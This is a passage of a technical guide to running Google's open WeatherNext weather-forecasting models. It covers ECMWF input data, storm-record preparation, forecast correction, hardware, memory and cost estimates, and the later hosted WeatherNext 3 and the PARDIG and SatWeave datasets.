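This difference affects tests on past weather as well as live forecasts. A test that starts from ERA5 can give the model information that no forecaster had at the time, which makes the model look more useful than it would have been. The weights also fit the HRES analysis better, because Google used it in the final training stage. ERA5 is good enough for learning the software, but scores from an ERA5 run are not comparable with those in the *Nature* paper.

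Analyses from other weather centres, such as the one used to start the US model GFS, have the same mismatch. A user can try them but should measure the loss of accuracy before relying on the forecasts.

### What ECMWF gives away

ECMWF has made its data much easier to obtain since Google released GraphCast in 2023. According to ECMWF's *Open Data Roadmap*, its entire catalogue of real-time data came under the CC BY 4.0 licence on 1 October 2025, and it no longer charges for the data themselves. It can still charge for delivery, and says these charges apply to high-volume users and enhanced delivery services.

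ECMWF also offers a large part of the catalogue free. These data include forecasts that start at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC, on the same 0.25-degree grid as WeatherNext. Users can download them from ECMWF or from copies on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud platforms.

The analysis that WeatherNext needs is the opening state of each ECMWF forecast, labelled step 0. To start a forecast at 00:00, a user takes step 0 from the 18:00 and 00:00 runs. ECMWF stores most of these values in 9 to 12 bits instead of 32, so the required fields for both times take up about 230 MB before further compression. Someone who runs the model every six hours needs only one new analysis each time, because they already have the other from the previous forecast.

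On 20 October 2026, ECMWF added free data on a finer 0.1-degree grid (about 11 km). This does not help WeatherNext users, because they would have to convert the data to 0.25 degrees, and ECMWF publishes it two hours later than the 0.25-degree version.

On the same day, ECMWF began to round its free data more coarsely to make the files smaller. It now stores temperature in nine bits, which allows 512 values on each map. If the temperatures on a map span 100°C, the values are about 0.2°C apart, so the rounding error is at most about 0.1°C. ECMWF considers this far smaller than the forecast error. Google trained the networks before the change, but the coarser rounding is probably too small to affect WeatherNext much.

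#### How long the free data take to arrive

ECMWF publishes the free 0.25-degree data at the end of its delivery schedule, after paying customers have received theirs. According to the *ECMWF* page of LuckGrib, a weather app for sailors, the complete 15-day forecast starting at 12:00 UTC on 8 August 2026 was ready for the app's users 8 hours and 3 minutes after the starting time. WeatherNext needs only step 0, which may be available sooner than the full forecast.

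If the delay for step 0 is similar, people who run WeatherNext on free data will get their forecasts later than users of Google's hosted forecasts. Google published its WeatherNext 2 ensemble about seven and a half hours after the starting time, so its finished forecast could be available before an outside user received the starting data. Running the weights still makes sense for someone who wants to change the model or work independently of Google, but not for someone who only wants the earliest forecast.

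ECMWF's own AI weather model, AIFS, may be a faster free source, because ECMWF releases its output as soon as it is ready. AIFS also starts from an ECMWF analysis, and its free data include step 0 (the starting state) and every WeatherNext input except sea surface temperature. A user would first need to check that the AIFS starting state closely matches the HRES analysis, since ECMWF may have processed it differently.

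#### Past analyses

ECMWF's free service keeps only the last 12 runs, or about three days of data. Anyone testing WeatherNext on the coming hurricane season should therefore start saving the analyses before the season begins. For older dates, ECMWF refers users to its historical archive, where service charges may apply.

### The missing sea surface temperature

Sea surface temperature is the only required variable missing from ECMWF's free medium-range data. In October 2026, ECMWF listed it among its future free seasonal products, but these were not yet available and would cover months instead of days.

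A user has several ways to fill the gap:

- **Order it from ECMWF.** This is the best match for the training data. The variable itself costs nothing, but ECMWF may charge for delivery.
- **Use skin temperature.** ECMWF's free data include the temperature of the Earth's surface, which is close to sea surface temperature over open water. It can differ on calm, sunny days, when a thin layer at the top of the sea warms up, and over sea ice it gives the temperature of the ice.
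- **Use another provider's map.** NOAA, for example, publishes daily sea surface temperatures. The user has to transfer them to the WeatherNext grid.

An older map of sea surface temperature may be adequate in most places, because the sea changes temperature slowly. The main exception is near a hurricane, which stirs up cold water and can cool the surface by several degrees within a day or two. Sea temperature matters most there, because hurricanes draw their energy from warm water, and a map from before the storm could give the model the wrong values.

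WeatherNext predicts sea surface temperature itself after the first step, so a user has to supply it only for the two starting times. Alet and colleagues do not report how much substitute data would affect the forecasts. A user could test this by ordering the real data for a few past dates, running the model with both and comparing the results.

National weather services may be able to get the data for less. When ECMWF opened its catalogue, it planned to drop data and service charges on full-resolution data for members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. ECMWF also has a separate WMO Support Dataset, which includes some variables that the free data lack, such as soil type. A weather service should check whether it can get sea surface temperature either way before paying for delivery.

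UCAR's *ECMWF IFS High-Resolution Operational Forecasts*, a US research archive, is another possible source for research on past storms. It includes sea surface temperature, but users should check its access conditions first.

### Correcting a forecast with the latest storm observations

When Alet and colleagues tested WeatherNext Cyclones, they adjusted a forecast from six hours earlier to match the latest storm observations, the same kind of correction that the NHC applies to late models.

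The researchers first called this "earlification". In the *Peer Review File*, Referee #3 objected that the word was hard to find in earlier research and seemed to be a new name for an established practice. They changed it to "interpolation", the usual term in hurricane forecasting, and added a diagram of the process to the paper.

Suppose it is 12:00 and the latest available forecast started at 06:00. It predicted that the storm would now have 90-knot winds, but the live TCVitals record shows 100 knots. The simplest correction adds the missing 10 knots to the rest of the forecast. If the old forecast gave 110 knots for noon tomorrow, the corrected one gives 120. The same method shifts the track if the storm is north of its predicted position.

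As a formula, the corrected value for a future time t is:

corrected(t) = old forecast(t) + w × (observed now − old forecast for now)

With w = 1, the full correction applies throughout. A forecaster can reduce w for later times, because today's error is less useful for predicting the storm's strength in five days.

A corrected 24-hour forecast is a 30-hour forecast adjusted to make it more current. The correction changes only the storm's own figures, so the maps of wind and pressure still show the storm where the old forecast put it. Referee #1 pointed out that this is not data assimilation, the process by which weather centres combine observations with a model to make an analysis, and the researchers agreed.

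The researchers chose not to give the network the storm's observed strength directly. They had trained it on IBTrACS, which experts compile after the event, and the real-time TCVitals data have different errors. A network that relied on storm observations might therefore have performed worse in live use than in tests.

#### Can users reproduce it?

To reproduce the basic correction, users need a forecast from six hours earlier, Google DeepMind's tracker and the TCVitals record. Google does not list the correction code among the release's contents, so users may have to write it themselves, but it takes only a few lines.

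Matching published scores exactly is harder because it requires the same choice of w and the same treatment of storms that the model has lost or placed far from their real position. GDMI scores also reflect the NHC's own version of the procedure.

Users who compare WeatherNext with another model should correct both forecasts in the same way. A referee asked Alet and colleagues about the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest winds. The official corrected version of HAFS does not include this distance, so they applied their own correction method to the uncorrected HAFS forecasts.

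A user who depends on free data may have to correct an even older forecast. If the analyses take about eight hours to arrive, the 06:00 analysis is not available until 14:00. At noon, the user would have to work with the 00:00 forecast, which is 12 hours old.

### Data for training

A group that wants to train WeatherNext from scratch needs the same three datasets as Google:

| Dataset | Period or number of storms | Approximate size | Where to get it |
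|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | January 1979 to January 2018 | 19.9 TB | ECMWF or WeatherBench 2 |
| HRES analysis | 2016 to the cut-off year | 0.5 TB per year | WeatherBench 2 or ECMWF's archive |
| IBTrACS | Nearly 5,000 storms | Very small in comparison | NOAA |

The sizes assume four bytes per number and no compression. For ERA5, there are 57,040 six-hourly states with 84 fields each, including rainfall:

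57,040 × 84 × 721 × 1,440 × 4 bytes ≈ 19.9 TB

Google DeepMind says it trained the model on "nearly 20 terabytes" of atmospheric data, which matches the size of ERA5 alone. The HRES analyses for 2016 to 2024 add about 4.6 TB, for a total of roughly 24 TB.

Fine-tuning requires much less data. A weather agency that fine-tunes the published weights on two recent years would need about 1 TB of HRES data, plus ERA5 rainfall for those years. The HRES analysis has no usable rainfall total, so Google took rainfall from ERA5 even in the final training stage.

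#### Preparing the storm records

IBTrACS combines records from agencies that measure storms differently. US agencies average wind speed over one minute, while some others average it over ten, which gives a lower figure for the same storm. Google used the US values for all oceans to keep the definition consistent. It also made a second wind variable from Chinese, Indian, French and Australian records, after converting each agency's figures to the US scale. The network was also trained on this variable, but the researchers did not evaluate it.

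Many records also have blanks for how far a storm's winds of a given strength extend. A blank can mean that nobody measured the extent, or that the storm had no winds that strong. Google filled in zeros where the maximum wind ruled out winds of that strength. For example, a storm with a maximum wind of 45 knots has no area of 50-knot winds. Treating every blank as zero would train the network on data that wrongly shows some powerful hurricanes as tiny.

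The newest records need extra care because the agencies revise them after each season. When the researchers added their 2025 results, the US figures for that year were still provisional, and less reliable outside the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Anyone who fine-tunes the model on the latest storms may have to do so again when the final records appear.

#### What Google redistributed

Google lists the weights and sample data among the release's contents, but not the full training data. For GraphCast and GenCast, Google DeepMind likewise only pointed to outside copies of ERA5 and the HRES analyses. For WeatherNext 2, Google's guide refers readers to the repository's README for training data information.

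Separately from the release, Google's research division maintains WeatherBench 2, which offers public copies of the weather data in a format designed for cloud computing. Users can read the variables and dates they need without downloading the whole archive. IBTrACS comes from NOAA, and users must convert its tables into grids before training.

Before starting, a group should check when the HRES data in WeatherBench 2 end. Repeating the training for the 2024 cut-off requires every analysis to the end of that year, and a fair test of WeatherNext 2 requires analyses from 2025 or later. If the WeatherBench 2 data stop earlier, the group will have to get the missing years from ECMWF's archive, possibly for a fee.

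## The hardware needed and how long a forecast takes

One TPU v5p, a chip that Google rents out for $4.20 an hour, can produce a full-resolution 15-day forecast in about a minute. A 50-member ensemble takes about 50 minutes on the same chip and costs about $3.50. People without a TPU need a graphics card or an ordinary computer with more than 50 GB of memory, or they can run WeatherNext 2-mini on a much smaller machine.

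### Speed by model and machine

WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones have the same architecture, so they need the same hardware. The table gives the time needed to run one ensemble member of a 15-day forecast.

| Model | Machine | Time |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 or WeatherNext Cyclones | TPU v5p | About 1 minute |
| WeatherNext 2 or WeatherNext Cyclones | Nvidia A100 or H100 graphics card with 80 GB | No published figure |
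| WeatherNext 2 or WeatherNext Cyclones | Ordinary processor with more than 50 GB of memory | About 96 minutes |
| WeatherNext 2-mini | TPU v4 | 20–25 seconds |
| WeatherNext 2-mini | TPU in a free Colab notebook | No published figure |
| WeatherNext 2-mini | Nvidia P100 graphics card, or an ordinary processor | No published figure |
| GenCast, for comparison | TPU v5p | About 8 minutes |

The TPU times for the new models come from the *Supplementary Information* to the *Nature* paper by Alet, Andersson and colleagues. They are consistent with the "less than a minute" Google gave for WeatherNext 2 at the November 2025 launch. Neither source states whether its figures include loading the weights and saving the results.

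A minute for 60 steps is about one second per step. On the converted model's Hugging Face page, kashif gives a time of 96 seconds per step on an ordinary processor, which comes to 96 minutes for a full forecast. kashif does not name the processor, and a large server might be considerably faster and a laptop slower.

Google's hosted service assigns one 80 GB A100 or H100 graphics card to each ensemble member, which is the best evidence of what the model needs. The full model therefore fits on such a card, but Google does not give the running time. Users can estimate it by timing a single step on their own card and multiplying by 60.

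The mini version's grid has a sixteenth as many points as the full model's, but in these figures it is only about three times as fast, partly because the researchers timed it on an older chip. Its main advantage is that it needs far less memory. According to Google's release notes, a P100, a chip from 2016, is enough to run it.

The first run takes longer because the converted version has to build the mesh and its links, which it then saves to disk for later runs. Building them takes a few minutes for the full model and a few seconds for the mini version.

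### Why a 0.74 GB network needs 50 GB of memory

The weights of one full-size network take up little space:

183.8 million parameters × 4 bytes ≈ 0.74 GB

The four networks together come to less than 3 GB, but kashif found that a single member needs roughly 50 GB, because the program also has to hold the intermediate results of its calculations.

One large set of results arises when the decoder transfers information from the mesh back to the grid. If the program stores 768 numbers for every link, it needs:

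3.11 million links × 768 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 9.6 GB

It may need several tables of this size at once, for example for the input and output of the same calculation.

The transformer can take even more. A simple program for attention, the process by which mesh points draw on one another, would compare every point with every other point in each of the six parallel calculations, and then discard the pairs that are too far apart:

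40,962 × 40,962 pairs × 6 × 4 bytes ≈ 40 GB

Most of these comparisons are unnecessary, because the 32-link limit means each mesh point uses only about 3,170 points, or 8% of the mesh. Storing only those pairs would take about 3 GB. kashif does not break down the 50 GB, but comparing every pair could account for most of it.

The same calculation gives only 1.7 GB for the mini version, because that version has a quarter as many mesh points and does four comparisons in parallel instead of six. It therefore fits on a small graphics card.

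#### Attention on TPUs and graphics cards

On a TPU, Google's earlier model GenCast avoids the unnecessary comparisons with a routine called splash attention, which skips whole blocks of pairs of distant mesh points. Splash attention does not work on graphics cards, so Google DeepMind provided separate instructions for switching to a routine that sorts the mesh points into blocks and compares each block only with itself and the blocks on either side.

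Both routines use the same weights, so switching between them requires no retraining, and their forecasts should differ only slightly because of rounding. The graphics-card routine still compares some pairs that are too far apart, which takes extra time and memory. WeatherNext's network is closely related to GenCast's, so WeatherNext users should check which routine the code selects before running it on a graphics card.

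#### Running members one at a time

The program needs up to 400 GB of memory to calculate eight full-resolution ensemble members together. It can instead calculate them one after another, which gives the same forecasts and needs about 50 GB however large the ensemble is. With the mini version, all the members usually fit in memory together.

A graphics card with 24 GB of memory, common in gaming computers, has too little memory for the converted full model. The public demonstration *Weather Model Comparison* runs ECMWF's AI model AIFS on a graphics card but runs WeatherNext 2 on an ordinary processor, because WeatherNext 2 needs more memory than the demonstration's default share of a card.

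### How long an ensemble takes

Members do not depend on each other, so a user can divide them among any number of TPUs:

time ≈ members per TPU, rounded up × 1 minute

| Number of TPUs | 50 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 4 | 13 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 8 | 7 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 64 | 1 minute | 16 minutes |
| 256 | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

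Google's live 50-member forecast uses 64 TPUs, one for each member it generates. The 960 extra members for the 1,000-member forecast run on 256 TPUs. Each TPU generates at most four of them, so the extra members should take about four minutes.

A 15-day, 64-member ensemble from WeatherNext 2 takes 64 × 60 = 3,840 runs of the network, because each member needs its own run at each of the 60 steps. Google describes the model as generating all 64 members "in a single forward pass", which could suggest that one run is enough, but the phrase makes sense as a contrast with GenCast's repeated passes.

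On the ordinary processor, 50 members would take 80 hours and 1,000 members about 67 days.

#### Disk space

Large ensembles also fill disks quickly. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts 84 weather fields at each step, so one uncompressed 15-day member takes up:

84 fields × 721 × 1,440 points × 60 steps × 4 bytes ≈ 21 GB

A 50-member forecast takes up about 1 TB of storage, and running four a day produces more than 4 TB. Few users need all of this data. The six surface fields of a 50-member forecast take up about 75 GB, and storm tracks take up almost no space. A user who only wants tracks can run the tracker on each member and then delete the maps.

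### What a forecast costs

In April 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* listed the v5p from $4.20 per chip-hour without a long-term commitment. The table's figures for the ordinary processor are based on a rented machine with 16 virtual processors and 60 GB of memory, which costs about $1.02 an hour at the rates in Google Cloud's *Compute Engine pricing* from May 2026. They also rest on the assumption that this machine would match kashif's 96 seconds per step.

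| 15-day forecast | TPU v5p | Ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 member | $0.07 | $1.62 |
| 50 members | $3.50 | $81 |
| 1,000 members | $70 | $1,625 |

The ordinary processor costs less per hour but about 23 times as much per forecast, because it is much slower. Using it makes sense mainly for people who already own a suitable computer.

Running a 50-member forecast four times a day on a v5p would cost $14 a day, or about $5,100 a year. Doing so only during the Atlantic hurricane season, from June to November, would cost about $2,600. These figures exclude storage, data transfer and TPU start-up time.

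Start-up time matters most when a user spreads a short forecast over many chips. Suppose each TPU takes five minutes to load the program and weights, and the user pays for that time. A 64-member forecast would then cost:

| Number of TPUs | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 minutes | $4.83 |
| 8 | 13 minutes | $7.28 |
| 64 | 6 minutes | $26.88 |

Eight TPUs would be a good compromise for most agencies. Google can use 64 efficiently because it runs forecasts continuously and does not need to start up its chips for each one.

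#### Discounts and other chips

Google Cloud charges $1.89 an hour for a v5p with a three-year commitment, but the customer pays for every hour, including those when the chip is idle. This is cheaper than the normal rate only if the chip is busy for more than about 11 hours a day. Running a 50-member forecast four times a day takes less than three and a half hours in total, so the normal rate is cheaper for an agency with no other work for the chip.

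Google also rents two cheaper TPUs, Trillium at $2.70 an hour and the v5e at $1.20. They have 32 GB and 16 GB of memory, against the v5p's 95 GB, so the full model may not fit on one chip without changes. The v5e would be a natural choice for the mini version. Both cheaper chips are available in Europe and Asia, whereas Google Cloud lists the v5p only in the eastern United States. In July 2026, Spheron, a company that rents graphics cards, noted that Google had not published an hourly price for its newer Ironwood chip.

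A graphics card that takes two minutes per member is cheaper to use than a v5p TPU only if it costs less than $2.10 an hour. If it takes four minutes, it has to cost less than $1.05 an hour.

Google's hosted service offers "Spot" machines at a large discount, but Google can take them back at any time. They are fine for research on past storms, where a user can rerun the missing ensemble members, but risky for a live forecast that has to be ready on time.

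### The cost of fine-tuning and training

At April 2026 prices, the 2,240 TPU-days of training for a set of four WeatherNext Cyclones networks would cost about $226,000 on v5p chips:

2,240 days × 24 hours × $4.20 ≈ $226,000

Alet and colleagues trained the 2025 research version on a mixture of v5p and Trillium chips. If all 2,240 days were on Trillium, training would cost about $145,000, so a similar mixture would probably cost between that and the all-v5p figure. These estimates cover one cut-off year and assume that everything works the first time. Training for all three cut-off years of WeatherNext Cyclones would cost three times as much.

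Neither paper gives a cost for fine-tuning, but comparing the two versions allows a rough estimate. The 2025 version took 490 TPU-days per network and WeatherNext Cyclones took 560. The main difference in training was 25,000 extra updates to the weights, so each update took about four minutes of TPU time:

70 days ÷ 25,000 updates ≈ 4 minutes per update

| Fine-tuning of one network | TPU time | Cost on a v5p |
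|---|---|---|
| 1,000 updates on six-hour forecasts | About 3 days | About $280 |
| 10,000 updates on six-hour forecasts | About 28 days | About $2,800 |
| All of Google's final training stage | About 137 days | About $14,000 |

The figures in the last row are much higher because that stage includes forecasts of up to eight steps, and the estimate assumes that an eight-step forecast takes eight times as long to train on as a one-step forecast. Fine-tuning all four networks would multiply every figure by four. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because Google may have used a different mixture of chips for the two versions and 5,000 of the extra updates trained only the cyclone output.

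A user can reduce the computation needed by updating the weights less often or by using fewer examples per update. Google used 64 examples per update, and using fewer would make each update less reliable.

Fine-tuning also needs more memory than forecasting, because the program has to keep or recalculate intermediate results from every layer to work out how to change the weights. A card that can run a forecast may therefore be too small to fine-tune the same network. Someone with a single card could start with the mini version, or train only the final part of the network, as Google did when it first added the cyclone output.

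### What a university or small weather agency could run

A group that wants a new forecast every six hours has to finish each one before the next set of starting data arrives. It will want to finish much sooner, because a forecast loses value as it ages.

| Equipment | What it could finish in six hours |
|---|---|
| One TPU v5p | Up to 360 members over 15 days |
| One 80 GB graphics card | 50 members, if each takes no more than 7.2 minutes |
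| One ordinary computer at kashif's speed | 3 members over 15 days, or 11 members over 5 days |
| One TPU v4 with the mini version | More than 800 members over 15 days |

**A university group** can run the full model for research without a large budget. One v5p could rerun a hurricane season of 50-member forecasts, made four times a day, in about 25 days for $2,600. Starting with a few storms would cost much less. NSF Unidata, which supports weather research at US universities, ran the published weights of two other AI weather models, FourCastNet and Pangu, on the academic cloud Jetstream2. It found that standard graphics hardware was enough to make forecasts, but that training still required immense resources.

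Free Colab notebooks are suitable for teaching and for learning the software, but they are a poor choice for regular forecasts because Google does not guarantee that a free chip will be available or that a session will stay open.

A small weather agency could run a 50-member forecast within the six-hour limit on one rented TPU, and probably on one 80 GB graphics card. The card would have to complete each step in 7.2 seconds, about 13 times as fast as kashif's processor. An A100 or H100 should easily be fast enough, but the agency should test one before buying.

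Faster hardware saves little time if the agency relies on free ECMWF data, which may arrive about eight hours after the forecast's starting time. With one TPU, the 50-member forecast would be ready almost nine hours after the starting time. Eight TPUs would make it ready only 43 minutes sooner.

A 1,000-member forecast would take too long on one TPU, but an agency could run it on 17 TPUs in about an hour, and could reserve such forecasts for dangerous storms. Running four a day for five days would cost about $1,400, plus the cost of start-up time.

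Owning the hardware would protect an agency from changes in Google's prices or services, but not from a loss of internet access during a hurricane, because the agency would still have to download a new analysis for every forecast. An agency in a storm-prone country might do better to run the model in a distant data centre and send its forecasters only the storm tracks and a few maps, which are small enough for a weak connection.

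## Open weights and Google's hosted services after the release

On 3 September 2026, four weeks after publishing the WeatherNext 2 weights, Google introduced WeatherNext 3, which it offers only as a service. In November it opened two datasets it had used to build the new model. People who run the August models can use these datasets mainly to check or retrain their rainfall forecasts.

### What WeatherNext 3 adds

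The published models start from an ECMWF analysis, which is about six hours old when it arrives, and a new one arrives every six hours. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the newest analysis is therefore always between 6 and 12 hours old.

WeatherNext 3 still needs ECMWF data from two times, six hours apart, but it also uses the 12 most recent hourly satellite mosaics. Each mosaic is a single map made from images taken by several geostationary satellites, each of which stays above a fixed point on the equator. The mosaic's 11 visible and infrared channels carry information about clouds, water vapour and temperature. Each mosaic is ready in about an hour.

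At 16:00 UTC, for example, the latest WeatherNext 3 forecast officially starts at 09:00. There is no 09:00 analysis, so the model uses ECMWF's three-hour forecast from 06:00, along with satellite images up to 14:00. Someone running the published weights on ECMWF's free data would probably have a forecast from the same 06:00 analysis, but without the later images.

Rasp and colleagues measured the benefit of hourly starts by comparing them with an otherwise identical model that started only every six hours. Hourly starts gained two to three hours of lead time for rainfall, mostly early in the forecast. The gain is useful for a fast-developing storm but makes little difference to a forecast for next week. According to Google's specification, only four of the 24 daily forecasts run for 15 days, and the other 20 stop after 48 hours.

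The new model also has finer grids for conditions near the ground:

| Output | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 | Main training data for WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m | 0.25° | 0.05° (about 5 km) | Weather stations, ships and buoys |
| Dew point at 2 m, a measure of humidity | Not available | 0.05° | Weather stations, ships and buoys |
| Wind and pressure near the surface | 0.25° | 0.1° (about 10 km) | ECMWF data |
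| Rainfall | 0.25° | 0.1° | ECMWF data and two satellite-based products |
| Cloud cover and solar radiation | Not available | 0.1° | ECMWF data |
| Temperature, wind and humidity higher up | 0.25° | 0.25° | ECMWF data |

Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes WeatherNext 3 as "roughly five times sharper" than WeatherNext 2, which is true only of temperature and dew point. The upper-air grid is the same as in the published models.

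#### Training on weather stations

For the 5 km output, Google trained part of the network on readings from about 5,000 airport stations and 15,000 stations in regional networks, and from ships and buoys. The network receives the exact height of each station and learns how local conditions differ from the grid-cell average. It can then predict the temperature at any place whose height is known.

Rasp and colleagues kept 5% of the land stations out of training and tested the model on the airport stations among them. For short forecasts, its temperature error was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble.

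Google expects the finer grid to help most in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, but the evidence is weaker there. The regional networks are mainly in Europe and North America. Early versions of the model had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The researchers reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values taken from ECMWF data. In such places, the model therefore learned partly from the same coarse data that real stations were meant to improve on.

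#### How much better the forecasts are

WeatherNext 3's errors for the upper atmosphere are about 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's, which is equivalent to about six hours of lead time. Rainfall forecasts improved more. Google advertises rainfall errors up to 60% lower than earlier global models' when measured against IMERG, a NASA satellite product, but it trained WeatherNext 3 on IMERG. The improvements of up to 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges are a fairer guide.

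The improvement for cyclones is much smaller. On storms from 2024, Rasp and colleagues found "relatively small, but consistent" gains over WeatherNext 2 in forecasting track and intensity, and a larger gain in forecasting the extent of winds one to three days ahead. However, the new model's ensemble members differed too little in storm strength and size, so the ensemble is more likely to understate the risk of an unusual outcome. The researchers suspect that the larger network may have overfitted the storm records.

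This happened even though Google had added a way to increase variety. WeatherNext 3 has two separately trained networks instead of four, and the program randomly switches off parts of them, a technique called dropout. In training, the forecasts that are scored together share one random choice, so dropout cannot supply the variety that the score rewards. In use, each member gets a different random choice at every step. This adds spread, which helps compensate for larger errors on weather the network has not seen.

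Individual WeatherNext 3 members also contain visible faults. The honeycomb pattern from WeatherNext 2 remains and is worst in the rainfall and station forecasts. In the station forecasts, a member can be slightly too warm or too cold over the whole globe, and the error changes abruptly every six hours when the program draws new random numbers. Medians and probabilities from all 64 members are mostly free of these faults, except in Antarctica. The faults would have more effect on a power grid simulation that uses one member at a time.

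### Where WeatherNext 3 is available

Google began using WeatherNext 3 in Search, Gemini, Maps, the Weather API and Earth Engine on the day of the announcement. Approved users can get the forecasts through BigQuery, Earth Engine and Cloud Storage, with the same split between recent and older data as before. The map blog GeoGarage (2026) reposted the announcement, including its invitation to view WeatherNext 3 live on Weather Lab.

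WeatherNext 3 predicts cyclones, but Google's list of variables available through the data service does not include the cyclone output. The service's archive starts in 2026, although Google is adding 2024 and 2025. Before using those years as a test, researchers should check which version made the forecasts, because Google trained the live version on data up to 30 June 2026.

Google had not released the weights of WeatherNext 3 by late November 2026. Its list of open models at that time contained WeatherNext 2 and its variants, WeatherNext Gen and WeatherNext Graph. The WeatherNext 3 paper directs readers to the forecasts, and the announcement does not mention a later release of the weights. Google published the WeatherNext 2 weights almost nine months after launching that model. A similar delay would put the release of WeatherNext 3's weights in about June 2027, but this estimate is based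 on only one case.

If Google did publish them, they would be harder to run. The network has 32 transformer layers instead of 24 and 1,024 numbers at each mesh point instead of 768. Since the size of a layer grows roughly with the square of that width, the transformer has about 2.4 times as many parameters:

(1,024 ÷ 768)² × (32 ÷ 24) ≈ 2.4

The 0.1-degree grid has six times as many points as the 0.25-degree grid. Google had to divide the mesh among the available chips to fit the model on them. A user would also need live satellite mosaics.

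### The PARDIG and SatWeave datasets

On 13 November 2026, Google DeepMind released PARDIG, a set of global rainfall estimates, and SatWeave, a collection of satellite mosaics like those WeatherNext 3 uses. Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) presents both as open datasets for Earth science.

| | PARDIG-NRT | PARDIG-LR | SatWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Rain and snowfall rates | Rain and snowfall rates | Images in 17 channels |
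| Period | 2016 to the present | 1999 to 2023 | PARDIG uses it from 2016 |
| Grid | 0.1° | 0.1° | PARDIG uses it at 0.1° and 0.25° |
| Delay | 2 to 8 hours | Historical only | About an hour for the mosaic in WeatherNext 3 |

PARDIG is licensed under CC BY 4.0, the same licence as the WeatherNext weights. Both versions are in Cloud Storage, and the historical archives are also in Earth Engine. The paper does not state SatWeave's licence, so users will need to check its terms in Google's separate guide.

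#### How PARDIG estimates rainfall

Only a small part of the world has rain gauges or ground radar. A radar on the Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM) satellite measures rain well over land and sea, but it sees a strip only about 245 km wide and returns to a given place once every few days. *PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that fills these gaps in coverage.

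The researchers gave the network ECMWF data and satellite images from a four-hour period and trained it to predict what the GPM radar had measured at the points it passed over. These inputs cover the whole globe, so the trained network can estimate rain even where the radar did not pass. For each point, it calculates the probability of each of 14 ranges of rainfall, and the program converts these probabilities into a single rate. It produces a new map every 15 minutes.

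The researchers did not use ground radar or gauges in training, so they could test PARDIG against both. Their main score is the critical success index:

score = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

Over the United States, PARDIG scored 0.48 for rain of at least 1 mm an hour, meaning that PARDIG and the radar both showed that much rain in 48% of the cases in which at least one of them did. The final version of IMERG scored 0.38 and ERA5 scored 0.28. For very heavy rain of 25 mm an hour, PARDIG scored only 0.12, but none of the other products scored more than 0.03. PARDIG's scores were no lower in 2024 and 2025, after its training period.

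PARDIG also beat IMERG at about 90% of 36,678 rain gauges. It did worse at some high mountain sites, and it underestimates winter precipitation in the Alps relative to summer. Its estimates may be less reliable at latitudes above 67°, which the GPM radar does not reach, and before 2008, when fewer satellite observations were available.

#### Do the datasets help people who run the August models?

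Neither dataset can start a forecast with the published weights, because WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones do not take rainfall or satellite images as input. The datasets also do not supply the missing sea surface temperature.

PARDIG is useful for checking rainfall forecasts, especially in countries without radar. WeatherNext 2 predicts rain in six-hour totals, so a user would have to add up 24 PARDIG maps:

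six-hour total = sum of 24 rates × 0.25 hours

Steady rain of 2 mm an hour would give 12 mm in six hours. The user would also have to average the finer PARDIG grid to match the forecast. One day of maps takes up about 2.5 GB uncompressed. PARDIG and the forecasts both rely on ECMWF data, so they could share some errors. Adding a few local rain gauges would make the check more independent.

A group could also fine-tune the published models to predict PARDIG's rainfall instead of ERA5's. Rainfall is only an output of these models, so they would still need the same input data. WeatherNext 3 predicts three rainfall products separately, and comparing those forecasts shows the possible benefit. Shalev and colleagues report that, in a test against US radar at six hours, its PARDIG-based forecast had about 30% less error than the one based on ECMWF rainfall and 15% less than the one based on IMERG.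 The older models might gain less because they lack satellite input and have a coarser grid.

SatWeave would be much harder to use with the open weights. A developer would have to build a new encoder for the images and train the network to use it. SatWeave is more valuable to a group that wants to build its own version of WeatherNext 3, because it supplies a major part of the training data.

### Comparing the ways to use WeatherNext

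| Route | Newest model available | Inspect or modify | Own starting data | Ensemble size | Real-time delivery | Cost borne by the user | Commercial use | Dependence on Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones | Yes | Yes | User's choice | User must arrange it | Computing, storage and staff | Yes | None after download |
| Hosted forecast data | WeatherNext 3 | No | No | 64 | Every hour | No data fee, but possible cloud charges | Yes, with limits on sharing recent data | Complete |
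| Hosted model service | WeatherNext 2 | Forecast settings only | Yes | User's choice | On request | Service fee and GPUs | Yes, but not for competing products | Complete |
| Weather Lab | WeatherNext 3 | No | No | Google's choice | Yes | None | Limits on sharing recent data | Complete |
| Google products | WeatherNext 3 | No | No | Not shown | Yes | None for public apps | Through the Weather API | Complete |
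| National Hurricane Center | Cyclone model of the WeatherNext 2 generation | No published right to do so | No | 1,000 | Near real time | Data and evaluation work | Not its purpose | High, though the centre has other models |

The entry for the hosted model service is based on Google's instructions for WeatherNext 2. Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather* advertises control over ensemble size and forecast length but does not name the model.

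The best choice depends on how quickly the user needs the forecast and whether they want to change the model. A flood agency that needs rainfall for the next 12 hours should try the WeatherNext 3 data. A researcher who only wants to change the starting data can use either the open weights or the hosted model service.

Open weights also stay the same until the user changes them. This suits an insurer that wants to use one model to compare storms from several seasons. Google can change its hosted data, and the switch to WeatherNext 3 renamed some variables, such as `2m_temperature`, which became `temperature_2m`. Customers who moved to the new data had to adjust their programs.

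### Use and tests since August

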